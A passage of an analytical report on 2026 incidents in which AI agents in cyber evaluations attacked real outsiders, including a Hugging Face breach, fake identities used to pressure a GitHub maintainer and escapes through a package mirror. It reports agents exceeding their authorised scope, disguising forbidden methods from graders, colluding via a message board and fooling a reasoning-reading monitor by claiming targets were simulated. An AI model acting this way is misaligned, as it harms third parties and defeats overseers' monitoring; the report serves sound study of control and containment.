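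Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three more Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) also often continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The mismatch between what models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

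Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than the others for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Its most common one was that the maintainer must be a bot because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, whereas honest confusion should have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

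Mythos 5's answers also got worse the more turns it spent on the attack, as it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers had another AI model, Opus 5, judge the evidence Mythos 5 had encountered. Opus 5 found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for one in a single run. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, which Anthropic also suspected in its own incidents.

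### How newer models behaved

The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how often models would start such an attack. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and named the permitted targets. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
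|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

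These results, from far larger samples, support the July ranking of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also show why a low rate may not mean much. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because it expected the attack to be impractical. A more capable version might find a practical way to do it.

GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret because, in 89 per cent of its runs, its output correctly identified the results of its commands as fabricated. It may have attacked only because it had detected that nobody was there, but the attacks were still outside the scope it had been given. Opus 4.8's rate could be too low because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

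The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum, but Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI say that they cannot confidently separate better alignment from a greater awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs, and the newer models raised it much more often. The newer models' stated reasons for stopping do not show which explanation is right, since a model that suspected a test of its character would also talk about scope and harm.

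Mythos 5.1 seems much less likely than Mythos 5 to start this particular kind of attack, but it is harder to say whether it is generally more careful. It tried to deliver malicious code in one of 300 runs here, but it took severely harmful actions in a third of Anthropic's own simulated exercises, and it often continued an attack when AISI placed it in the middle of one.

### Anthropic's assessment

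In its own analysis, published the same day, Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities to pressure the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". That is a serious charge by the company's own standard. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* pointed out in August that Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

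When Anthropic also replayed the transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack on the GitHub project in 83 per cent of replays, and three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The July attack was therefore typical of Mythos 5 in that position, but a model in the same position could have acted differently.

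XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the incident about as serious as the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published earlier. The model strayed somewhat less from its task this time because it tried the permitted methods first. Its actions in the eight other out-of-scope runs included trying to log in to a real developer's GitHub account and repeatedly guessing the evaluation computer's password. The password guessing is hard to reconcile with AISI's August statement that no agent had attacked its systems, unless the computer counted as part of the exercise.

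Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. It also warned that the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The AISI study is more cautious about monitoring, noting that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the package incident.

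The two analyses agree on a lot, but they were not entirely separate, because AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings while they worked. AISI has also given the transcripts to METR for an independent review, but METR does not seem to have published any findings as of early December 2026.

### Can there be a security failure without an escape?

The first public statements emphasised different parts of the problem. Anthropic stressed that AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions" and that there was no evidence of an escape (Liu and Gold, 2026, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the models "took deliberate, deceptive actions they had not been asked to take". AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

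Arguably, this was not a security failure. The sandbox worked as the operator had configured it, and there was no flaw to patch. AISI had weighed the risk of internet access and accepted it, as other evaluators commonly did. If an employee uses an office telephone to defraud someone, we normally blame the employee, not the telephone system. The harm was also directed outwards, from the agent to strangers, which makes this a safety failure by Qi and colleagues' criterion.

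The comparison with an employee is less convincing when the employee's job is attacking computers. A company that hires professional hackers would be expected to agree their targets in writing and monitor their work. Security engineers also try to limit what authorised users can do, as well as keep intruders out. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a user should have only the access that the job requires. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but they could also open accounts, send messages and publish code, which the task did not require.

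This side of the argument is stronger because AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It therefore knew how to restrict a connection but left this one open. An informed decision to accept a risk can be sound security engineering even if it turns out badly, but AISI based its decision on what older models could do.

The prevention test supports both sides. A live monitor could have stopped the attack, and so could a network that let agents download files but not post anything. A simple list of approved websites might not have been enough, because the attack happened on GitHub, which is also an obvious place to get tools. The Kimi K3 case showed the same weakness. A more careful model would also have prevented the harm.

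The remainder test gives a clearer result. Closing the connection would protect outsiders but leave a model that tried to attack them in 60 per cent of simulated challenges. Replacing Mythos 5 with a better-behaved model would leave an open, unmonitored connection. There were therefore two failures, one in the model and one in the environment. The environment failure was a security failure even though no barrier broke, because AISI gave its agents more access than they needed and did not check how they used it.

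eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic has likewise blamed both security controls and the model's behaviour. AISI now holds that testing environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. By that standard, the environment had already failed before Mythos 5 did anything wrong, and it was failing during the 44 runs in which five other models caused no trouble. Runs like those are easy to mistake for evidence that open access is safe.

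## Were the models only doing what they were told?

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, many security specialists did not accept that the models had failed. They argued that the agents had carried out their assigned task, that OpenAI had made ordinary security mistakes, and that talk of rogue AI exaggerated the danger or excused the people in charge. Most of them said this in July and early August, before OpenAI and the METR and Redwood reviewers described the agents' instructions and reasoning.

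### The case for a specification failure

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said the model was doing what it was asked. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, agreed in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Mogull (2026), chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote much the same in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*.

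If they are right, this was a specification failure, and the people who set the task are at fault. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace*, Oliver Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, listed three mistakes they made: building a test that measured success by whether the model reached an objective, relaxing some of the normal controls, and underestimating the model's ability to find an unexpected route.

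Some AI safety researchers described the facts similarly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the model "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal", and he saw no sign that it was secretly pursuing a different one. But Nolan's article classes reward hacking as misalignment too, though a milder kind than secretly pursuing a different goal.

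Woodward's full remark, which ends "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically," is also less favourable to the model than the part people usually quote. He was denying that the agent had run amok, but it could still have broken the rules. A student who steals an exam paper is trying to pass the exam, but has not done what the teacher asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected in the same article that breaking into someone else's systems was clearly not an acceptable method.

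Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, argues more generally that human language always leaves goals underspecified, so a model can behave like a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. OpenAI could add a line saying that stolen answers don't count, but a clever model might find another loophole.

This is a good argument against relying on better prompts, but it does not rule out a fault in the model. If no instruction can be complete, a model has to infer what people mean, and training it to do so is alignment work. Miessler, in *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer*, compared the attack to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone for the iron in their blood. The example worries safety researchers because the AI does what it was asked.

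Schneier also assumed that the model had not understood the difference between solving the task and stealing a solution, but the evidence published since then suggests that it did.

### What ExploitGym's instructions allowed

A model that escapes from a sandbox may simply be following instructions. Nolan reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of one after testers told it to try. In other cases, the instructions don't specify which methods are allowed. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, describes an experiment in which an OpenAI model had to beat a strong chess engine. The model wrote that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly, and altered the game's files so that its opponent resigned.

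Under ExploitGym's public instructions, the agent must analyse a particular program, attack a particular server and retrieve the flag from it. The attack must make meaningful use of a given vulnerability. If the agent merely triggers that vulnerability and then succeeds through an unrelated one, the solution does not count. An attack on Hugging Face therefore falls outside the instructions in both target and method.

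Many of the agents already had the flag by a route that these instructions ruled out, and they were looking for a way to disguise how they had got it. This doesn't fit one possible defense of the model, which is that the instructions define a valid solution without listing forbidden actions. On that reading, an agent could break into Hugging Face for information and still comply, as long as its final answer used the right vulnerability.

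In July, nobody outside OpenAI could be sure that the company had used the public wording. Wijk and colleagues later confirmed that the agents' instructions made the restriction clear and included a warning that any other approach would fail. This is probably the strongest evidence against the specification-failure argument.

The agents' behaviour also complicates Forrester's criticism that a benchmark which does not penalise boundary violations gives a model every reason to look for unintended paths. OpenAI's scoring had no such penalty, but the agents expected to be penalised for using the wrong method, so they tried to fool the grader.

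The specification-failure argument is stronger for Anthropic's incidents, because those prompts wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on the search for the flag. AISI's case is mixed, because its prompt listed the permitted targets but sometimes prohibited the intended solution. OpenAI's instructions had a related defect, since they required a method that could not work on many tasks. That explains why agents got stuck, but agents are not authorized to attack someone else because their task is impossible.

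### What the agents understood

One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Agents on the message board called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen a flag obtained by the forbidden shortcut, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags. They would have had little reason to do this if they had thought the shortcut was allowed.

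Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, but they ran AI classifiers over only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question. Even if no agent in a random sample of 30 held that view, almost 10 per cent of all agents could still have held it. With a sample of 10, about a quarter could have. The evidence that many agents knew they were breaking the rules is strong, but it does not show that all of them did.

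The reviewers thought that some agents could also have taken other agents' requests on the message board as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher suggested that training in teamwork might explain this. An AI classifier classified 25 of 100 agents that joined the attack as responding at least partly to an assignment or a division of labour. This is the strongest remaining argument that the models did what they were told, but the other agents had no authority to change the task or override their users' instructions.

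Some agents gave up their own tasks after other agents persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make them fail but might help the group. One such agent had a very large budget left and worried about forfeiting its chance, then decided, "Sacrifice rational." It already thought its chance of success was close to zero, so this was not pure altruism, but it does not fit an agent single-mindedly pursuing its assigned goal.

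Models have broken clear instructions in other tests. METR describes one in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of credit for computing services and found free computing power online. It recognised that this violated the instructions, but did it anyway and passed. According to Nolan, METR could not confidently measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often.

Some apparent violations are less clear. Another OpenAI model bypassed its sandbox to post benchmark results on GitHub, although OpenAI had told it to report them through an internal Slack channel. But the benchmark's instructions conflicted with OpenAI's, so specification failure at least partly explains what the model did.

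Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggests why models might put a score ahead of their instructions. Models that had gone through extensive reinforcement learning but no safety training became more likely to follow the grader's preferences when these conflicted with the user's or developer's. This makes it more plausible that the same tendency caused the Hugging Face attack, but does not prove it.

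### Were the mistakes preventable?

The second argument is that poor security was to blame. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Axios that when safety depends entirely on the test environment, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model". Forrester's analysts blamed the combination of reduced refusals and failed containment. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have isolated the test environment, but acknowledged not knowing the details of the setup. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not been monitoring whole sequences of actions.

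Several of these critics have something to sell. Varadarajan runs a security company, Saxe co-founded one, and Axios noted a growing market for products that secure AI sandboxes. Forrester used its post to promote AEGIS, its security framework, as the "first and only" one designed exclusively for threats from AI agents. Casper, an academic, was just as critical.

Later evidence supports much of their diagnosis. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out. But some of the mistakes were more basic than others. Failing to notice an internet connection is a simple error, whereas even the software's maker did not know about the flaw in OpenAI's package mirror.

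None of this justifies the words "not the model" in Varadarajan's remark. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, the agent got out through the package mirror instead. The block stopped one attempt but did not make the agent less willing to break out, so a misaligned model can be harmless as long as containment holds. At AISI, five models had an open and poorly monitored connection and did not use it against anyone, which shows that an environment can be unsafe even when the models in it behave well.

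Better security would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and the model was also misaligned. Both can be true because misalignment is about how a model tends to act, not about what could have stopped the harm. Zvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, described a failure of supervision "on top of the misalignment and infrastructure failures".

Some security companies also allow for both. Forrester warned that agents can pursue "authorized goals through unauthorized means". Nathaniel Jones of Darktrace argued in TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* that a legitimate goal does not guarantee legitimate behaviour, and that the surrounding infrastructure must enforce the limits.

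### Exaggeration and excuses

Some of the press coverage was dramatic. Newport's *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?* quotes the Wall Street Journal calling the attack "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and the Associated Press alluding to *The Terminator*.

Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, blamed the AI developers and accused them of "fear-mongering" in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*. Antani said Horizon3.ai had seen similar breakouts in 2019. During one trial on a co-founder's home network, an agent found the control page for a sound card, looked up the default password and logged in. A badly configured firewall then let it scan other systems.

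Evan Peña, co-founder of the security company Armadin, described an agent that was given a simple capture-the-flag exercise and tried to break out of the machine hosting it in case the flag was outside. Both companies work on defences that use or control AI agents, so their leaders benefit from seeming to have understood the problem before the large developers did.

Their experience is a reason not to treat every escape as a historic event, but it also suggests that the problem comes partly from the agents. Peña's team had to add guardrails and rules of engagement, and Peña described the agent as wanting "to win at all costs". Antani and Peña both recommend treating agents as insider threats, like staff who might misuse their access, which would make little sense if agents only did what they were told.

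The Hugging Face attack was also much larger than these examples, involving about 700 agents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called it "a major warning shot" and admitted having been very wrong beforehand about its scale. People who evaluate dangerous AI have a professional interest in such warnings too, but this investigator had studied the agents' records.

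Other critics suspected a publicity stunt. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told TechRadar that the timing of the disclosures suggested either a stunt or inattention. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, called Anthropic's disclosure an "unimpressive marketing move". Neither offered evidence that anyone had staged an incident, and the timing has simpler explanations. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the incidents at Anthropic and Meta both happened in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. Hugging Face had also reported the attack on it to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

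Schneier makes the more plausible charge that OpenAI turned "a major security failure" into a PR opportunity. A developer can gain from an embarrassing incident if it makes the model look powerful. This is a reason to be sceptical of the company's account, but it does not explain why the model acted as it did.

The word "rogue" can also draw attention away from the people who removed the filters, chose the tasks and let the run continue. Calling a model misaligned should not excuse its developer, which trained it and decided where to run it. As Hobbhahn told Scientific American, "You have to be able to contain it." Calling the problem a misconfiguration can be just as convenient for the developer, since it suggests a small mistake that can be fixed quickly and can shift the blame to a contractor.

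### Telling the explanations apart

A third possibility, besides specification failure and misalignment, is that OpenAI deliberately removed whatever would have restrained the models. Its first disclosure said that the models' cyber refusals had been reduced. This could have meant that OpenAI had switched off external filters or weakened the models' own training.

The attack would be direct evidence that OpenAI's alignment training had failed if the models had received it in full, but much weaker evidence about whether it works if OpenAI had left it out or weakened it. Whichever training the models had received, OpenAI had failed to contain them and had not noticed for days. In July, therefore, the incident was stronger evidence about containment and monitoring than about OpenAI's alignment methods, even if the agents had broken their instructions.

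The August reports settled part of this question. Wijk and colleagues understood that the internal research model was neither a helpful-only model nor one built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol was the publicly released model with its cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and acknowledged in its technical report that training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

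That last finding gives the specification-failure argument some new support, because a reward is also a kind of specification, and OpenAI's rewards sometimes favoured behaviour that the company did not want. OpenAI pointed out that unwanted shortcuts are hard to distinguish from useful ones in training because users often want a model to find shortcuts. The models may therefore have done what their training rewarded even though their prompts prohibited it. In that case, a specification failure during training helped to cause the misalignment, and correcting the evaluation's prompt would not fix the training.

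The reports did not say what alignment training the research model had received. OpenAI removed some details of the model's training and use from the outside review. Its own report says that research workloads often lack production safeguards, and it lists "model training" as one of them. This suggests that the research model may have had less alignment training than a released model, so the July concession still largely applies to it.

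GPT-5.6 Sol was a released model, so its participation is better evidence of OpenAI's usual methods. But Sol accounted for few of the agents involved, and nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what share of Sol agents joined in without knowing how many the company launched.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence from the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Specification failure | The instructions permit the act or leave it open, and the agent believes that it is allowed | The instructions restricted the method, and many agents knew that the attack was out of scope; some may have treated other agents' messages as orders |
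| Misalignment | The agent recognises a boundary and crosses it, and does similar things in other tasks | Agents acknowledged the boundary and continued; OpenAI found related cheating in training |
| Deliberate removal of safeguards | The same model behaves acceptably, or filters stop it, once the developer restores what it removed | The filters were off and would probably have blocked many of the actions; the research model's full training is undisclosed |

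These explanations can overlap. Research on models whose developers had reduced or removed their refusals found that some wrote in their reasoning about ignoring human values. Removing a safeguard through training could therefore itself make a model more misaligned, whereas switching off an external filter would not.

OpenAI's later experiment does not settle whether this was a specification failure. Its production software and instructions cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but OpenAI changed both together, so the result does not show how much the wording mattered. The result may not apply to the research model either, because OpenAI locked that model away after the incident and did not say which model it had tested. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent had found both the Hugging Face credentials and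 the first way to extract secrets from the company's servers.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that the company risks confusing measures that limit the symptoms of misalignment with measures that reduce misalignment. To separate the two, researchers would have to change one thing at a time and compare each result with the original setup. They could add a sentence forbidding attacks on other systems, restore the filters, or use a version of the model with fuller alignment training.

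They would also need to know what the model understood before the change. In AISI's experiment, Mythos 5 didn't mostly stop attacking the developers until it was explicitly ordered to, even though it had shown, when asked, that it knew the attack was out of scope. A model may therefore behave better after a clearer instruction even if it understood the earlier one.

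## Which repairs followed, and what can each prevent?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all started repairs before anyone had settled what kind of failure the incidents were. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the intrusion was driven by models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Its repairs address both security and misalignment.

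A test harms outsiders only if the agent reaches the outside world, misuses that access, and is not stopped before it does damage. Repairs to the environment reduce the chance of outside access. Better-designed tasks and changes in training are meant to make misconduct less likely, and monitoring is meant to catch it in time.

### The environment

OpenAI first restricted its research workloads' connections. It required every workload to run in a small virtual machine, initially blocked all outbound network access, and removed the package mirror from its research sandboxes. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model and its close relatives, but on 29 July they found one more version still running.

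The new design described in OpenAI's technical report assumes that an intruder may already control any single machine or service. High-risk code written by models runs in its own virtual machine behind two separate sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. The design also requires OpenAI to isolate, restrict or replace every service the sandbox can reach, which addresses the route through the package mirror. The outer controls are needed because agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters between 13 and 19 July, and could probably have disabled controls that ran only inside it.

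The design still leaves a small opening because high-risk workloads can use a cached internet service, which supplies stored web content, when a particular workflow needs it. On 26 May, agents had used OpenAI's existing web cache to write to Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials and to set up a relay to the wider internet. OpenAI found no evidence linking this activity to the July attack. The new rules are stricter, but the cache now needs close scrutiny, which the package mirror didn't get.

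Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and now asks its unreleased models to try to break out of them. It also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic's test environments therefore contained setup mistakes, as Irregular's did.

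AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, and its staff must now justify internet access case by case. In August, AISI said it wanted to keep the realism its evaluations need. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the institute later decided to run future evaluations without internet access. That would be safer, but the tests might again underestimate what agents can do. AISI has also been looking for earlier misconduct it might have missed. By August, it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews.

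Checks for stray connections and tighter network controls would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular and AISI. OpenAI's incident would have been harder to prevent because its agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, warned in July that nothing guarantees future models won't find such flaws too.

Having a model attack the sandbox before the evaluation is a promising response, because defenders can use the same model they are about to test. But they need to let it try often enough, or the sandbox could pass the rehearsal and still fail in the evaluation. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a certain flaw in each run. It would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw in a rehearsal of 100 runs, but about an 86 per cent chance in an evaluation of 20,000 runs.

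Defence in depth helps with flaws that the rehearsal misses, and an agent's attempts on the next layer give monitors more chances to detect it. This works only if the layers are independent. If two firewalls run the same software or accept the same password, an agent that finds one flaw or learns the password may get through both.

### The task

AISI now checks that its instructions are correct and that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Anthropic follows internally the practices it asks of outside testers, which include confirming that each challenge is solvable and phrasing limits as instructions. For example, "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access", so the limit still applies if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake.

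ExploitGym's creators hadn't meant to include impossible tasks, but Wijk and colleagues point out that it isn't always easy to tell whether someone can turn a given vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI could have dropped the 198 tasks that its models had never solved, but a stronger model might reveal new abilities by solving some of them. Testers who want to measure the most a model can do will probably have to keep some tasks that may be impossible.

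Testers can give the agent an acceptable way to stop. In reruns where Anthropic gave its research model this option, the model took it every time. A model with this option might give up on tasks it could have solved, so testers need to check whether the option lowers scores on tasks with known solutions.

OpenAI's best evidence on the effect of instructions comes from an experiment in which its production setup cut attempts to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The production instructions for Codex, its coding agent, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, while the comparison runs used the short, generic instructions OpenAI normally gives research models.

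That is a very large effect for a change that requires no retraining, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the rate "can" fall this far. It also describes the setup as ChatGPT's in one part of the report and Codex's in another, so it isn't clear exactly what it tested. Testers would need to know whether agents with the production setup still solve as many tasks. If they don't, some of the improvement may come from agents trying less hard, in which case the test would no longer measure their maximum ability.

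Better instructions don't prevent every attack, even when a model understands them. In AISI's experiment, explicitly ordering Mythos 5 to leave the developers alone stopped most of its attacks but not all, and telling it that its target was a real person had no effect.

### Monitoring

OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, responders then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or they must pause the activity. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the agents but let the run continue. OpenAI is also building a system to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

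An hour is fast enough for some attacks but too slow for others. OpenAI's agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems after they first ran commands there. But the malicious package that Mythos 5 published was online for less than an hour, and 15 machines installed it in that time.

Anthropic's new classifier avoids this delay. When it detects an escape attempt or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is also building live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the scope.

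Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three incidents it disclosed in July. These included the cyber classifiers from its released models and auto mode, a feature of its programming product Claude Code that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. The offline monitor is a Claude model that reviews transcripts afterwards, mainly to look for sabotage.

| Share of turns or actions flagged | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
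|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, looking only at the model's actions | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Incident flagged; no percentage given |
| Offline monitor, without the model's reasoning | About 50% | No figure given | None |

The offline monitor flagged about 50 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications can make models harder to monitor.

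But hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake. In its reasoning, the internal research model correctly concluded that its target was real and described the harm it had done. The offline monitor flagged this reasoning but nothing in the model's commands or their results, perhaps because the harm was hard to see from those alone. Developers could run one monitor that is given the reasoning and another that is given only the actions, and investigate if either raises an alarm. Together, they would have caught both incidents, though they would also produce more false alarms.

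False alarms also limit how useful the other monitors can be. When Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers on the full transcripts, they stopped each exercise within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking task. They would have prevented the incidents, but only by stopping the tests themselves, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them, or auto mode, in cyber evaluations. Auto mode, by contrast, blocked few of the internal research model's actions, possibly because its instructions allow normal capture-the-flag activity, which the attack closely resembled.

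Any flag from the cyber classifiers is enough to end the session, but auto mode refuses the flagged action and lets the agent continue. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack on the real company after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and met further refusals. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have eventually stopped Mythos 5, but it hasn't tested this enough to know how often the model would get past it.

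OpenAI ran a similar check with its own reviewing model, which examines actions that need special permission. In preliminary experiments, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested from the Hugging Face incident.

These results show that the developers could have detected much of what happened, but the results are weaker evidence about future incidents. Anthropic reports that its new blocking classifier reliably catches the behaviour in its three incidents, but it built the classifier after seeing those incidents. A fairer test of a monitor would use attacks its designers had never seen. It would also include many harmless runs, to measure how often the monitor interrupts them.

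### Training

Anthropic has some direct evidence that different training would have made Mythos 5 behave better. The company teaches models to respect boundaries through training exercises it calls alignment environments. In one kind, developers take an ordinary task and add a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible. The model receives a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

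To measure the effect, researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and compared two ways of continuing. They tested both results in simulated scenarios, where an AI grader scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The midway version averaged about 5.2, the final Mythos 5 about 4.1, and a version trained with a wider range of alignment environments about 2.8. The version with the additional environments therefore improved by about 2.4 points, roughly twice the 1.1-point improvement of the final Mythos 5, which was trained without them.

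Anthropic could have included some of these exercises in Mythos 5. It trained one version with a few early exercises and another without them. It also penalised the second version for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness.

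The experiment doesn't show that the earlier version would have avoided the attacks, because the researchers tested a larger set of exercises than Anthropic had at the time. They also measured biased reasoning, and a model can reason accurately about the danger and still act recklessly. But the episode shows that a developer can easily miss an important difference between versions. Anthropic's tests at the time hardly distinguished the two, and it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

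Removing faulty training environments may matter as much as adding good ones. In April, before Anthropic knew of any of the incidents, it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. It used the flagged environments again only after fixing them. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

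To test the effect of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight production models ever did. This supports OpenAI's suggestion that rewarding cheating helped cause the real attack. However, the experiment used a Claude model rather than one of OpenAI's, and the simulated break-ins were deliberately easy, so it measured willingness to attack, not ability.

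OpenAI is changing its own training in similar ways. It will increasingly grade models on how they complete a task, and reward them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New exercises teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, which could help them resist the kind of pressure that spread on the message board. OpenAI is also setting thresholds for intervening when models misbehave during training. No outside review has checked whether these changes work, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation excluded OpenAI's planned repairs.

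The main uncertainty is how far good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others, and a model's record in training is an imperfect guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Late in training, Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 both showed mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2.5 per cent of episodes, but Opus 4.6 scored far worse than Mythos 5.1 in the simulated tests. The comparison is rough because the two models trained on different exercises. Anthropic also considers it unclear how closely the mild forms relate to the severe one in Mythos 5's attack.

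Developers can try to repair a model after an incident by training it on exercises based on the incident until it passes, but the model could learn to pass them without becoming more careful elsewhere. Anthropic now includes simulations of the summer's incidents in its standard pre-release tests. Good results on those tests will be weaker evidence that a model is careful in general if Anthropic's training exercises come to resemble them closely.

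Anthropic's newest models offer some evidence of broader improvement. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 averaged about 1.6 and 1.7 for biased reasoning, which Anthropic hadn't been closely tracking when it trained them, so it couldn't have trained them specifically to do well on this test. Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably correct the specific faults behind its incidents, but it describes robustly aligning extremely powerful future models as an unsolved problem. Better training will probably reduce the number of attacks, but developers can't yet rely on it in situations they haven't tested.

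### When the model makes its own access

A simple calculation shows how the repairs work together. The chance that a run causes harm is the chance of outside access, times the chance of misconduct given access, times the chance that monitoring misses the misconduct. The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates of real rates.

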